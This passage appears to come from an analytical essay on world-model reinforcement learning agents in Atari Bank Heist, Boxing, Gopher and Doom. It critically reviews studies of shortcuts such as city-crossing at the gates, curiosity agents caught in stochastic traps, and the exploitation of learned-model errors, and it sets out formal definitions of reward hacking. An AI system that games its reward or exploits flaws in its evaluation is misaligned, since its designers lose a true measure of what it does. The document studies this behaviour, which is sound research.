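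Discounting can keep an agent from taking a shortcut even if its critic is perfect. A reward of 100 points in ten seconds is discounted to 64 points under DreamerV3's settings and 10 under STORM's. If the alternative is 20 points immediately, DreamerV3 should wait for the larger reward, while STORM should take the 20 points. These figures are calculated from the agents' settings, and measuring how much discounting changes their behaviour would require an experiment with matched discount factors.

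### Learning without imagination, and searching before each move

A model-free agent with a replay buffer, such as DQN, can also train on the same accident many times. But the buffer contains only what the agent did, so to learn what happens if it turns round sooner, it has to go back to the door in the real game. PPO, another common model-free method, reuses each experience less. In Hafner and colleagues' experiments, it trained on each batch three times before collecting new data.

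A world-model agent should need fewer repetitions in the real game than a model-free agent to learn a shortcut. DreamerV3 outscored the model-free agent SPR on Atari 100k, which is some indirect support for this. But other model-free agents have come close to model-based ones with equally little play, so a learned model is not the only way to learn a lot from a few examples. Scores also don't measure how many times an agent had to perform a particular trick before it became a habit.

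MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, uses its learned model differently, to search through possible sequences of actions before each move. The model predicts the rewards of these actions and the value of the positions they lead to, and MuZero chooses its move based on the search. It also trains its policy on the search results, and trains its value estimates on rewards from real play.

MuZero can use a shortcut as soon as its model predicts one, even if its policy has never favoured the actions it requires, but a false prediction can also change its very next move. Its model learns to predict rewards and values without having to reconstruct the screen, so it should be less likely to miss a small object or brief event that brings a large reward.

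I inferred both points from the design. After 200 million frames, the agents' scores in Bank Heist are similar: 1,083 for DreamerV3, 1,077 for MuZero and 946 for PPO, against a human record of 82,058. Agents with similar scores can still behave differently. A closer comparison is difficult because, as Hafner and colleagues note, MuZero's designers did not release their code and the algorithm is hard to reproduce.

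### Newer agents

The 2025 Atari agents mostly change the parts of the training loop and keep its order. TWISTER trains its world model to tell apart situations several steps ahead, which could help it follow a delayed reward. Simulus breaks each screen into a set of symbols and predicts them one after another. Both still alternate between real play, model training and imagined practice, so both must still come across a shortcut by accident in real play first.

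*Optimistic World Models* (2026) adds a term to the dynamics loss of DreamerV3 and STORM that deliberately biases the world model. The term trains the model to treat a transition as more likely if it turns out better than the critic expected, and less likely if it turns out worse. Another term keeps the predictions from becoming too certain.

The researchers aimed to make agents explore more efficiently and tested both versions on Atari 100k. In the example of the refilling room, such an agent would overestimate the chance of finding treasure behind the door and go back to check sooner. It should therefore discover real shortcuts faster, but also pursue more false ones. The learning curves show average reward, from which readers cannot separate these effects.

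*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, describes Dreamer 4, an agent that never plays the real game during training. It learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from a fixed set of recordings, practising only inside its world model. An Atari agent trained this way could learn a shortcut only if the recordings contained it or the model predicted it, and it could not check in the real game during training whether the shortcut worked.

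## Changing cities for points in Bank Heist

Bank Heist has something close to the hypothetical room that refills whenever the player leaves and comes back. Every time the player's car changes city, the banks appear in new places, so an agent can look for its next bank by driving to another city instead of searching the streets. Model-free agents and DreamerV3 have learned to do this, though not all of them for the same reward.

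### Rules and points

Bank Heist is a 1983 game in which the player drives a getaway car through four maze-like cities and robs banks. Farama Foundation's *BankHeist* documents the Atari environment and its rules. Police cars appear when the player robs a bank, and the player can destroy them by dropping dynamite. The player starts with four lives and loses one by running out of fuel, getting caught by the police or driving over dynamite dropped earlier. The car leaves a city through the side of the screen. Entering a new city fills the tank, so the player eventually has to change cities to avoid running out of fuel.

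Arcade History's *Bank Heist* lists the points:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Robbing the first bank | 10 |
| Robbing each further bank, up to the ninth | 10 more than for the one before, so 90 for the ninth |
| Destroying a police car | 10 with one car in pursuit, 30 with two, 50 with three |
| Leaving a city after robbing nine or more banks | 93, 186, 279 or 372 on the first level, depending on the city |

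The bonuses for leaving go up by 372 points on each later level. A player who robs nine banks in the first city and then leaves earns 450 points for the banks and a bonus of 93, for a total of 543, plus any points for destroying police cars. Destroying police cars also makes more banks appear in the city. The scoring therefore favours destroying police cars and robbing at least nine banks before moving on.

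Arcade History's list doesn't make clear whether the value of the banks resets when a player leaves a city early. The bonus depends on robbing nine banks in one city, which suggests that the count starts again in each city. If it does, a player who robs one bank per visit never gets more than 10 points for it.

### When crossing pays

Crossing between cities can bring more banks than driving around, even if most crossings bring nothing. In an example with invented numbers, a crossing takes 10 steps and puts a bank within reach 20% of the time, while driving through the maze to a bank takes 60 steps:

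- Crossing: 0.2 banks ÷ 10 steps = 0.02 banks per step
- Driving: 1 bank ÷ 60 steps ≈ 0.017 banks per step

In 600 steps, or 40 seconds of play, the crossing agent makes 60 crossings. On average, 12 of them bring a bank each and the rest bring nothing. The driving agent robs 10 banks in the same time.

Crossing has only a small advantage, which disappears if the chance of a nearby bank falls to one in six. It also disappears if the agent needs another 10 steps to reach a nearby bank, because each bank then takes an average of 60 steps (five crossings of 10 steps, plus the 10 at the end). Small details, such as the layout of the streets near the exit, could therefore determine which habit an agent learns.

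If the value of the banks resets in each city, the driving agent earns more points than the crossing agent. In 540 steps, the driving agent robs nine banks and earns 543 points, including the bonus. The crossing agent robs about 11 banks at 10 points each, for a total of about 108. Discounting narrows the gap, but with DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, the driving plan is still worth about 175 points at the outset, compared with about 54 for the crossing plan.

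An agent that trains on clipped rewards gets a reward of 1 for either a 10-point bank or a 90-point bank, so its rewards don't reflect this difference. The crossing plan is still slightly better for it, with about 11 rewards against 10. Clipping may partly explain why Toromanoff and colleagues' model-free agent, which trained on clipped rewards, kept changing level to collect the same bonus again.

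The example also leaves out the risks of being caught and of running out of fuel. Every robbery brings a police car, and a long drive gives the police more time to catch the player. Crossing to another city refills the tank, so an agent that keeps crossing never runs out of fuel. For an agent that steers badly, reducing these risks could matter more than the time it takes to find a bank.

### Crossing for surprise

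*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that moved endlessly between cities, although it earned nothing for robbing banks. It was a curiosity agent, rewarded only for its own prediction errors. A network predicted certain features of the next screen, and the agent received more reward the further off the prediction was. Predictions should be worst in unfamiliar places, so seeking out errors should lead the agent to explore. The agent was model-free because it used the network only to calculate the reward and trained its policy on real play.

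Curiosity of this kind fails when an event stays unpredictable no matter how often the agent sees it. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, because a curious agent could watch a screen full of static forever. A stochastic trap is a source of unpredictable events that holds an agent this way.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues spotted a stochastic trap in Bank Heist while watching gameplay videos from an earlier paper on curiosity. The agent repeatedly drove in and out of the maze while dropping dynamite. Its network could not predict where the banks would reappear or when the dynamite would explode, so both kept producing reward.

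The console is deterministic, so the banks don't reappear at random. Their new positions must depend on something in its memory that the network doesn't receive as input or hasn't learned to use. This makes no difference to a curiosity agent, but without sticky actions, an agent that trains on the score could learn a sequence of moves that always makes a bank appear next to the car.

The curiosity agent's crossings also raised its score, because a bank occasionally reappeared on top of the car and the agent got the points. To measure exploration, Mavor-Parker and colleagues counted how many pixels of the maze the car crossed in an average episode. This number fell sharply as the score began to rise, so anyone who looked only at the score would have thought the agent was exploring better.

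The researchers then corrected the reward for unpredictability. The new agent's network predicts each feature of the next screen and also how large its squared error is likely to be:

reward = (actual value − predicted value)² − expected squared error

The agent averages this over all the features. Suppose a feature turns out to be 0 or 2 with equal probability. The best prediction is 1 and the squared error is always 1, so an ordinary curiosity agent keeps earning a reward of 1. The corrected agent learns to expect an error of 1, so its reward falls to 0. In Bank Heist, the corrected agent visited more of the maze than the ordinary one but got a poor score.

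The original agent hacked its curiosity reward. The designers wanted this reward to make the agent explore, but the agent collected it by going back and forth across the edge of the maze. Its score rose only as a side effect, because the score was not used in its training.

These results come from three seeds. The conference version of the study, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues' *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs* (2022), used five seeds and reports how much of the maze the agents covered, but not their scores. There, the ordinary curiosity agent again began to explore and then fell into the trap. Most of the other curiosity methods seemed fairly unaffected, but they didn't explore especially well.

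In the conference version, one of the corrected agents, which predicted raw pixels, found almost the opposite strategy. It robbed no banks, so the police never chased it and it could explore for extremely long episodes. It covered the maze well in four of its five runs, and in the fifth it eventually stopped exploring. Despite its excellent exploration, it got the lowest possible score, because an agent can't score without robbing banks or meeting police.

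### The same trap with a low score

In *Curiosity in Hindsight*, Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023) report that the Bank Heist trap lowered an agent's score. They compared two curiosity agents that used their predictions only to calculate rewards. BYOL-Explore predicts its own learned summary of future screens, and its reward is the prediction error. BYOL-Hindsight works the same way, but after each event it also receives a summary of what was unpredictable about that event, so its reward depends mainly on what it still can't explain.

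The researchers illustrate the idea with a bet on a die. Someone who knows the game can't predict the roll but isn't puzzled by the result, so they have nothing to learn from betting again. BYOL-Hindsight should likewise stop exploring to see where the banks reappear once it has learned that they move.

In Bank Heist, BYOL-Explore made little progress, while BYOL-Hindsight scored far higher, both when curiosity was the only reward and when the researchers added the game's own points. The same happened with and without sticky actions, so sticky actions can't explain why the result differs from the earlier one. Like the 2021 study, this comparison used three seeds.

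Both results may be correct despite their apparent conflict, because each study compares its trapped agent with a different alternative. An agent that crosses endlessly and sometimes lands on a bank could score more than one that wanders through the maze, but less than one that robs banks efficiently. When the reward includes the game's points, an agent free of the trap can also be expected to learn to rob banks.

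The trapped agents may also have behaved differently. Jarrett and colleagues take their description of the trap from the earlier work and report only scores for Bank Heist, not how often BYOL-Explore crossed between cities. An agent that got most of its surprise from dynamite would find few new banks and might blow itself up. The two teams also used different training algorithms and had their networks predict different features. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to run both agents under the same settings and record their crossings as well as their scores.

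Jarrett and colleagues use the score as a measure of exploration, which is risky in this game. They cite the 2022 version of the earlier study, which leaves out the finding that the score rose as exploration fell. BYOL-Hindsight's high score shows that it avoided whatever limited BYOL-Explore's score, but showing that it explored more would require a measure of how much of the maze it visited.

### DreamerV3 at the city gates

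DreamerV3 learned to change cities repeatedly while training on the score, without a curiosity reward, in a modified version of Bank Heist that Barsainyan and colleagues built. The first version of their paper covered only Breakout and Boxing, with two seeds. The second version, from September 2025, added Gopher and Bank Heist and used three seeds.

The researchers trained DreamerV3 and STORM, which are both model-based, on the ordinary Bank Heist and on four modified versions. Each run lasted 100,000 steps, and the researchers then tested the finished agent over 100 episodes. These are the average scores:

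| Version of Bank Heist | DreamerV3 | STORM |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified game | 562.30 ± 320.74 | 1015.73 ± 148.43 |
| Random action replaces the agent's choice with probability 0.3 | 197.63 ± 20.76 | 128.03 ± 31.41 |
| Car teleports to another city with probability 0.001 | 663.60 ± 587.85 | 467.80 ± 507.74 |
| Game alternates every 600 steps between unmodified and hidden city blocks | 682.67 ± 476.90 | 267.70 ± 295.86 |
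| City blocks hidden in 75% of frames | 849.80 ± 514.15 | 43.10 ± 22.85 |

In the version with random actions, the researchers excluded most actions that drop dynamite so that the car would not immediately blow itself up.

The most striking results come from the version that hides the city blocks, which form the maze. The software can hide objects by briefly changing the game's memory while it produces the image, so the blocks should still stop the car when the agent can't see them. If the software makes a separate random choice for each frame, the agent sees the maze in one frame out of four on average. It would go sixteen frames in a row, about a second of play, without seeing the maze only 1% of the time. An agent with even a short memory would therefore nearly always have seen the streets recently.

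In this version, DreamerV3 stayed near the gates between cities, repeatedly changing cities and robbing nearby banks. STORM drove all over the cities and averaged 43.10 points, roughly what a player gets for two or three banks. In the unmodified game, STORM had scored nearly twice as much as DreamerV3.

Barsainyan and colleagues conclude that DreamerV3 made the game smaller and more predictable by staying near the gates, rather than really learning to cope with uncertainty. The blocks near the gates presumably disappear as often as the others, but an agent that stays there needs to know only a few of them, whereas STORM needed to know the whole maze.

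If the gate behaviour is an exploit at all, it exploits the game rather than DreamerV3's world model. DreamerV3 may have practised it in imagined rollouts, but it earned its 849.80 points in the game that the researchers had set up. Banks also move when the player changes city in the original game. Hiding the blocks only made this rule more useful compared with driving through the maze.

The researchers' changes to another game, Gopher, seem to have created a shortcut. In Gopher, a farmer earns points by filling in the holes that a gopher digs. In the modified version, filling a hole sometimes fails and earns nothing. DreamerV3 averaged 11,333.53 ± 14,761.12 points in this version, compared with 3,235.27 in the ordinary game. One run with about 28,400 points and two with about 2,800 would produce this average and spread. The researchers attribute the result to the way their code cancels rewards.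 If they are right, the shortcut would not exist in ordinary Gopher.

### What the scores can and can't establish

The Bank Heist averages are rough because each agent was run with only three seeds. If the figures after the ± sign are standard deviations across seeds, DreamerV3's result with hidden blocks could come from two runs that scored about 1,147 points and one that scored 256. The researchers report that DreamerV3 used the gates consistently, but its scores must have varied between runs.

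Welch's t-test, a standard statistical test, gives an idea of which differences are reliable. If DreamerV3 and STORM were equally good with hidden blocks, a gap as large as the observed one would occur about 11% of the time, and the equivalent figure for the unmodified game is about 12%. Neither result would usually count as significant, and earlier reproductions of the two agents also differ on which is better at the unmodified game. The evidence for STORM's fall from 1015.73 to 43.10 is much stronger, since a change that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. DreamerV3's rise from 562.30 to 849.80 could easily be due to chance, so there is little reason to think that hiding the maze helped it.

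The largest gap in the evidence is that Barsainyan and colleagues do not report how often DreamerV3 changed city. This number can't be worked out from the score. If bank values reset to 10 in each city and the agent robbed one bank per visit, 850 points would take 85 banks. If the value carries over between cities and stays at 90 after the ninth bank, 13 or 14 banks would be enough. Points for destroying police cars would lower both figures. The agent may have changed city constantly, or only somewhat more often than a normal player who needs fuel.

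The paper also doesn't make clear whether DreamerV3 stayed near the gates in the unmodified game. If it did, hiding the blocks did not cause the behaviour, and the agent was probably stuck with a mediocre strategy, because STORM scored far more in that game. If it did not, DreamerV3 changed its play because the maze was hard to see, which would be much more sensible.

Counting the crossings in all five versions would answer this question. To test why the agent goes to the gates, a further version could keep the banks in place when the player leaves. If the agent still crossed constantly, it could not be doing so for fresh banks, but might be seeking fuel or escaping the police. Barsainyan and colleagues do not seem to have published such tests since, and no other group appears to have repeated the experiment.

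### Good play or a hack?

There is a good case that DreamerV3 was just playing well. The aim of Bank Heist is to rob as many banks as possible, and DreamerV3 did rob banks. Players can change city at any time, and they have to do so to get fuel. Using the edges of the maze is also reasonable, since the game's programmer, Bill Aspromonte, advised players that the wraparound passages are the best way to shake off the police. A person who could see the streets only a quarter of the time might also stay close to a familiar exit.

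The case against calling this reward hacking is that the game's scoring already discourages it to some extent. Rising bank values, new banks for destroying police cars and a bonus after nine robberies all encourage the player to stay in a city and deal with the police. An agent that leaves after one or two banks gives up most of these points. It would be odd to call its strategy a hack of the score merely because it ignores some of the ways to score.

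The stronger objection is that DreamerV3's score is poor evidence of the ability the researchers wanted to measure. They hid the maze to test whether an agent could act well with incomplete information, and DreamerV3 scored highly while needing little of the missing information. But the reward was still the game's score, and nobody had told the agent to explore the cities, so the behaviour defeats the purpose of the benchmark much more clearly than that of the game.

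Barsainyan and colleagues treat DreamerV3's preference for the gates in Bank Heist as a shortcut that inflates its score, but they called similar behaviour in Boxing adaptive, when the agents kept their opponent in view. In both games, the agent played so that the hidden part of the screen mattered less. The main difference is that in Bank Heist this also meant avoiding most of the city.

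## Why two world-model agents learned different behaviour

When Barsainyan and colleagues hid the city blocks in Bank Heist, DreamerV3 kept to the gates and STORM drove all over the cities, although the two agents learn in much the same way. They have different world models and training settings, and they may have trained under different rules about lost lives. Barsainyan and colleagues also ran each agent only three times. Nobody appears to have changed these factors one at a time, so the cause is unknown, but some explanations fit the evidence better than others.

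STORM may not have had a strategy. It averaged 43.10 points, and Zhang and colleagues report a score of 14 for random play, so it had learned very little. It may have driven around because it couldn't find its way to the banks. In that case, the question is why STORM failed where DreamerV3 did not.

### Memory of the maze

The obvious explanation is a difference in how the agents use memory, since the blocks were visible in only about a quarter of the frames. DreamerV3's encoder uses its memory of earlier screens, so its encoding of the current screen can include streets that have just disappeared. STORM's encoder doesn't, so whenever the blocks are hidden, its policy has to rely on the transformer for the layout of the whole maze.

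Giving a policy the transformer's hidden state may cause problems. When Zhang and colleagues gave STORM's policy only this hidden state, the policy's behaviour in Pong resembled catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses skills it has already learned.

STORM also has less context for its imagined rollouts. It starts each rollout from eight stored steps, with a 10% chance (0.75⁸) that none of them shows the maze. DreamerV3 starts its rollouts from points along stored sequences of 64 steps. If its memory is empty at the beginning of each sequence, about 5% of its rollouts start without any view of the maze. This difference seems too small to explain why one agent scored 20 times as much as the other.

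Results from other games are also evidence against a general weakness in STORM's memory. Barsainyan and colleagues tested three versions of Breakout that hid the ball or part of the screen, and STORM outscored DreamerV3 in all of them, though it was far behind in the ordinary game. When the agents could see only a random circle of the screen, DreamerV3's score fell 97%, from 60.71 to 1.89, which is similar to STORM's 96% drop when the blocks disappeared in Bank Heist. DreamerV3 did better than STORM with hidden information in Boxing and Gopher, though mostly by small margins. If memory explains STORM's drop in Bank Heist, the problem must be specific to remembering a maze.

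### Discounting, exploration and lost lives

STORM's heavier discounting should have made the gates more attractive. In the earlier example with invented numbers, driving from bank to bank is worth about 175 points and crossing between cities about 54 with DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997. With STORM's factor of 0.985, driving is worth about 11 and crossing about 12. STORM gives little weight to the valuable later banks and the bonus for leaving, so it loses little by settling for quick 10-point robberies.

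Differences in exploration don't explain much either. Both agents get the same small bonus for varied choices. DreamerV3 also takes 1% of its actions at random, or about one every seven seconds, and Zhang and colleagues list no such rule for STORM. Random actions might have helped DreamerV3 discover the gates, but STORM drove all over the cities, so it should have had plenty of chances to find them too.

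The rule about lost lives is a possible confound, because STORM's training data mark each lost life as the end of play. *Implementation of STORM*, the readme for the agent's code, includes "life_done" in its default name for a training run and describes the supplied settings as those of the published study. Barsainyan and colleagues used this code's default settings except for the number of test episodes, so their STORM very probably trained under this rule.

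The rule their DreamerV3 followed is less clear. The readme for *dreamerv3 torch* contains nothing about lost lives, so the answer has to come from the code's configuration. If the rules differed, the two agents were trained on slightly different tasks. Similarly, Hafner and colleagues list the early resets of another agent, EfficientZero, among the reasons it is hard to compare with DreamerV3.

Even so, ending STORM's play at a lost life would be a poor explanation for the behaviour at the gates. This rule gives the agent more reason to avoid dying. In Bank Heist, changing city refills the tank and helps the player escape the police, so the rule should push STORM towards the gates. The effect is probably small, because STORM's discounting gives little weight to anything more than a few seconds after a death. The rule could matter more when comparing scores in the ordinary game, where STORM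 did better.

Anyone who repeats the experiment should also check that both agents have the same sticky-action setting. The example commands in STORM's readme load v5 of the games, which uses sticky actions by default, repeating the previous action 25% of the time. Barsainyan and colleagues built their own environment software, so both agents may have had the same setting in their experiment.

### Chance, and two other games

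Barsainyan and colleagues report that DreamerV3 used the gates consistently. Suppose this means that all three of its runs did so and none of STORM's three did. If the choice of agent made no difference and three of the six runs discovered the gates, the chance that all three would be DreamerV3's is 1 in 20. That is some evidence of a real difference between the agents, but six runs are too few to rule out luck.

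Luck matters in Boxing, where runs of the same agent learned different strategies. In one version, the opponent is visible for the first 300 steps, or about 20 seconds, and then disappears from 70% of the frames. One of DreamerV3's three runs learned to score as much as possible before the opponent began disappearing. DreamerV3's average of 42.21 ± 35.54 would fit one run at about 83 points and two at about 22. In that case, without the high-scoring run, DreamerV3 would have looked no better than STORM, which averaged 22.44.

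Scoring early is a sensible response to a predictable handicap, and it works in the real environment, so it is not model exploitation. But it defeats the purpose of the test, which was to see how an agent copes after the game changes.

Both agents found the same shortcut in the version of Boxing that hid the right half of the ring 75% of the time. They kept the opponent in view by staying at a distance or moving around to force it into the left half. DreamerV3 scored 61.74 and STORM 45.41, compared with 84.22 and 86.18 in ordinary Boxing. The shortcut evidently doesn't require a particular kind of sequence model.

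Chance may also explain DreamerV3's very high average in the modified Gopher, where 30% of the farmer's attempts to fill a hole fail and earn nothing. That average probably came from a single run of about 28,400 points. STORM averaged only 950.67.

Barsainyan and colleagues suspect their reward-cancelling code, but the rule itself shouldn't help an agent, because each hole takes more attempts to fill and still earns points only once. Their software also has a setting in which failed attempts earn points, but this would raise the average points per hole by only 43% (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43), while the best run scored nearly nine times the ordinary average. Any exploit must therefore involve some other side effect of the code.

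The best run may also have learned to play well. Hafner and colleagues report that DreamerV3 scored 87,600 in ordinary Gopher after 200 million frames, so an agent can reach 28,400 points without exploiting the researchers' code. Testing that run's policy in the ordinary game would help show which explanation is right, because such an exploit would not work there.

### Testing predictions with hidden blocks

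Barsainyan and colleagues also tested the two world models directly. In the first test, they started from one position in Bank Heist, with the blocks either visible or hidden, and measured each model's error in predicting the next screen. The error was the negative log-likelihood, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the screen that actually came next. They then subtracted the error with the blocks visible from the error with the blocks hidden, so a positive number means that the model predicted worse when the blocks were hidden at the start.

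The test covered three actions, each followed by a screen with visible or hidden blocks. These are the differences, calculated from the published errors:

| Action and next screen | DreamerV3 | STORM |
|---|---|---|
| No action, blocks visible | −0.36 | −4.93 |
| Forward, blocks visible | 0.31 | −3.22 |
| Reverse, blocks visible | 0.41 | −6.07 |
| No action, blocks hidden | 6.02 | −1.38 |
| Forward, blocks hidden | 1.07 | 1.32 |
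| Reverse, blocks hidden | −0.56 | −5.65 |
| Average ± standard deviation | 1.15 ± 2.46 | −3.32 ± 2.86 |

Barsainyan and colleagues conclude that DreamerV3's world model relies heavily on a clear first view and is more brittle than STORM's. Their evidence is very weak. One case accounts for nearly all of DreamerV3's average, which falls to 0.17 without it. If a hidden start made no difference, an average at least this far from zero would occur about 30% of the time.

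The published results for that case are also inconsistent. For DreamerV3, they label the screen that follows no action as the one that follows a move forward, but for STORM they label it as unchanged. This may be a misprint. If it isn't, the two models' tests differed.

STORM's result is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce it about 4% of the time. But all six cases start from the same position, so they are not really independent. STORM also predicted better after seeing less, which is odd. Perhaps it had adapted to hidden blocks, since blocks were hidden in three quarters of its training frames.

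A second measure also suggests that comparing STORM's errors with DreamerV3's is risky. Barsainyan and colleagues report the distance between the code each model predicted and the code its encoder produced. For STORM, this distance is about 115 in every case, or three to ten times the negative log-likelihood. If both numbers described the same prediction, the distance could not exceed the average negative log-likelihood, so they probably measure different things.

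Even a reliable result would leave cause and effect unclear. DreamerV3 might stay near the gates because its world model handles hidden streets badly, or the model might handle them badly because the agent stays near the gates and rarely sees the other streets.

### Errors after the game changes

Barsainyan and colleagues next used the version of Bank Heist that alternates every 600 steps between the ordinary game and hidden blocks. They compared each model's dynamics loss, its error in predicting the next code, before and after the change. DreamerV3's loss grew by a factor of 6.94, from 5.4 to about 37, and STORM's by a factor of 5.04, from 4.5 to about 23. DreamerV3's starting figure has a spread of ±15.8, so its ratio is very rough.

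The researchers take this as a sign that the world models cope badly with change, but much of the increase may be unavoidable. Even a perfect model can't know whether the next frame will hide the blocks. Both world models describe a screen with 32 symbols and predict each one separately, so they can pay for this uncertainty many times over. With a 75% chance of hidden blocks, the average cost for each affected symbol is:

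−(0.75 × ln 0.75 + 0.25 × ln 0.25) ≈ 0.56

If hiding the blocks changes all 32 symbols, the total is about 18, which would account for all of STORM's increase and more than half of DreamerV3's. This is a rough upper estimate, because some symbols may describe other things, such as the car. A better test would measure the same loss in agents that trained only with hidden blocks. If their loss were just as high, alternating between the two versions would not be the problem.

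### The claim about variance

Barsainyan and colleagues also conclude that both world models underestimate the game's variance "by 300×". They base this on their test with random teleports, which gave these figures:

| | Increase in real variance | Increase in predicted variance |
|---|---|---|
| Test with DreamerV3 | 299.097 | 0.00465 |
| Test with STORM | 323.904 | 0.01216 |

The figure of 300 is the approximate increase in the real variance, not a ratio. The ratio of the real increase to the predicted increase is about 64,000 for DreamerV3 and 27,000 for STORM.

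Such enormous ratios could result from a difference in units. Farama Foundation lists pixel values from 0 to 255 for the game's screen, while the decoder that Hafner and colleagues describe for DreamerV3 produces values between 0 and 1. Variance grows with the square of the scale, so changing from one scale to the other changes it by a factor of 255², or 65,025:

- DreamerV3: 299.097 ÷ 65,025 ≈ 0.0046, compared with a predicted increase of 0.00465
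- STORM: 323.904 ÷ 65,025 ≈ 0.0050, compared with a predicted increase of 0.01216

If the units did differ, DreamerV3 matched the increase in variance almost exactly, and STORM overestimated it by a factor of about 2.4. No model could have passed the test as the researchers interpreted it, because the variance of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25.

This arithmetic doesn't establish an error, because the researchers may have converted the values to the same scale first, and the close match for DreamerV3 may be a coincidence. Checking the analysis code would settle the question. A match in total variance also wouldn't prove that DreamerV3 had learned about teleports, since a model's predictions can vary by the right amount for other reasons.

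### Scores from other studies

Other studies of ordinary Bank Heist don't reveal a stable difference between the two agents. These are the averages after 100,000 steps:

| Study | DreamerV3 | STORM |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 649 | 641 |
| *Masked Generative Priors Improve World Models Sequence Modelling Capabilities* | 752 | 375 |
| Lu and colleagues | 145.5 | 852.5 |
| Barsainyan and colleagues | 562.30 | 1015.73 |

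Each agent came first in two of the four studies. STORM's highest average is 2.7 times its lowest, and DreamerV3's is more than five times its lowest. With this much variation, a theory of why either agent is better at the ordinary game may be explaining a difference that arose by chance.

Longer training doesn't separate the agents' scores much either. The model-free agent PPO and the model-based agents MuZero and DreamerV3 all score around 1,000 points after 200 million frames. In the runs by Barsainyan and colleagues, STORM scored about as much after a five-hundredth of the play. The human record is more than 75 times as high, so PPO, MuZero and DreamerV3 may all get stuck at the same obstacle, but we can't tell from their scores what it is or whether they play alike.

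Very different strategies can produce a score of about 1,000. An agent that robs nine banks in the first city, collects the bonus for leaving and robs nine more in the second city earns 543 + 450 = 993 points, plus any points for destroying police cars. If bank values reset in each city, an agent that robs one bank per visit needs 100 banks to earn 1,000 points. The first agent has learned to navigate two mazes while dealing with the police, while the second may know only a few streets near the gates.

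Comparisons with human scores have the same limitation. Lim and colleagues, who introduced the JEDI agent, divide the Atari 100k games into those where agents do better and those where people do. Barsainyan and colleagues began with Breakout and Boxing because agents do better in both. In Bank Heist, DreamerV3's averages in the four studies are all below the human reference score of 753, one of them by a single point, while some of STORM's are higher and some lower. With the blocks hidden, DreamerV3 averaged 849.80, more than the human reference player, who could see the whole maze, even though the agent avoided most of the city.

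## Shortcuts that exist only in the learned model

Some agents have learned tricks that exploit errors in their world model and don't work in the real game, unlike DreamerV3's shortcut at the gates in Bank Heist, which earned real points. The best-known example of such a trick comes from the shooter Doom, not an Atari game.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from the other side of a room. The agent's score was the number of steps it survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute. They trained a world model on 10,000 recorded episodes of random play to predict a compressed version of the next screen and whether the agent would die. They then trained a small policy entirely inside the model, using an evolution strategy that favoured policies that survived longest.

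In early experiments, the agent learned to move in a way that, in some rollouts, kept the model's monsters from firing at all. If a fireball did start to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving in a certain way. These tricks do not work in Doom itself.

The policy could find these shortcuts more easily because its input included the hidden state of the network that generated the imagined game. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. The policies of DreamerV3 and STORM also receive the hidden state of their world models.

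### Adding randomness to the model

The Doom model assigns probabilities to many possible next screens and then picks one at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random this choice is. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the likeliest outcome, and at a high temperature it picks unlikely ones more often. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy at each of five temperatures and tested it in 100 episodes of the real game:

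| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

A random policy survived for 210 steps on average, so the policies trained at the two lowest temperatures had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the model's monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. The model was not random enough to produce the sudden change from a scene without a fireball to one with a fireball. Almost any policy got a near-perfect score in the model, so scores during training did not distinguish good policies from bad ones.

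At higher temperatures the monsters did fire, and the agent had to learn to dodge. Randomness also disrupts tricks that depend on steering the model into an exact state, much as sticky actions disrupt precisely timed tricks in real Atari games. The imagined fireballs moved less predictably than real ones, which would explain why the policy trained at a temperature of 1.15 did better in Doom than in the model.

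Too much randomness makes the imagined game too hard to learn from, and the real score fell again at a temperature of 1.30. Finding the best temperature required trying the policies in the real game.

### Why training finds the errors

An agent can exploit errors in its model without looking for them. Suppose it can choose among 100 behaviours that are all worth 50 points in the real game. Its model's prediction for each one is off by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The errors roughly cancel out over all 100 behaviours, but the highest predicted score will typically be about 75, and the agent will pick that behaviour and get 50.

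Here the agent loses nothing, because all the behaviours are equally good. If some were worth 60 points and others 40, it could easily pick one worth 40. Training in imagination repeats this kind of selection at every update, over far more than 100 possible behaviours.

Noise in the predicted rewards is much less dangerous if it averages out to zero. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) proved in *On Training in Imagination* that such noise does not bias REINFORCE, a basic method of training a policy. It only makes the updates more erratic, and using more rollouts reduces this effect.

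Unlike this noise, a trained network's errors usually recur whenever the agent returns to the same situation, so more rollouts give the agent more practice at exploiting them.

### Two definitions

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation as a disagreement about which of two policies is better. Let J(π, T) be the expected discounted return of policy π when T determines what follows each action. If T is the real game and T′ is the learned model, they are exploitable when the available policies include some π and π′ for which:

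J(π, T) > J(π′, T) and J(π′, T′) > J(π, T′)

In words, π earns more than π′ in the real game, but the model predicts that π′ earns more than π.

The definition is adapted from one for reward hacking, which Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They kept the game the same and compared two reward functions, such as the intended reward R and the reward R′ on which the agent trains. These are hackable when there are two policies for which:

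J(π, R) > J(π′, R) and J(π′, R′) > J(π, R′)

π earns more of the intended reward, but π′ earns more of the training reward. In Kangaroo, for example, π could climb to the joey while π′ stays on the bottom floor and punches monkeys.

A world model such as DreamerV3's can be wrong about both transitions and rewards. It might predict that a car will pass through a wall to reach a bank, which is a transition error, or that the agent will earn points for robbing a bank that isn't there, which is a reward error and a case of reward hacking under the formal definitions. Both errors affect the policy in the same way, so it makes sense to call both cases model exploitation.

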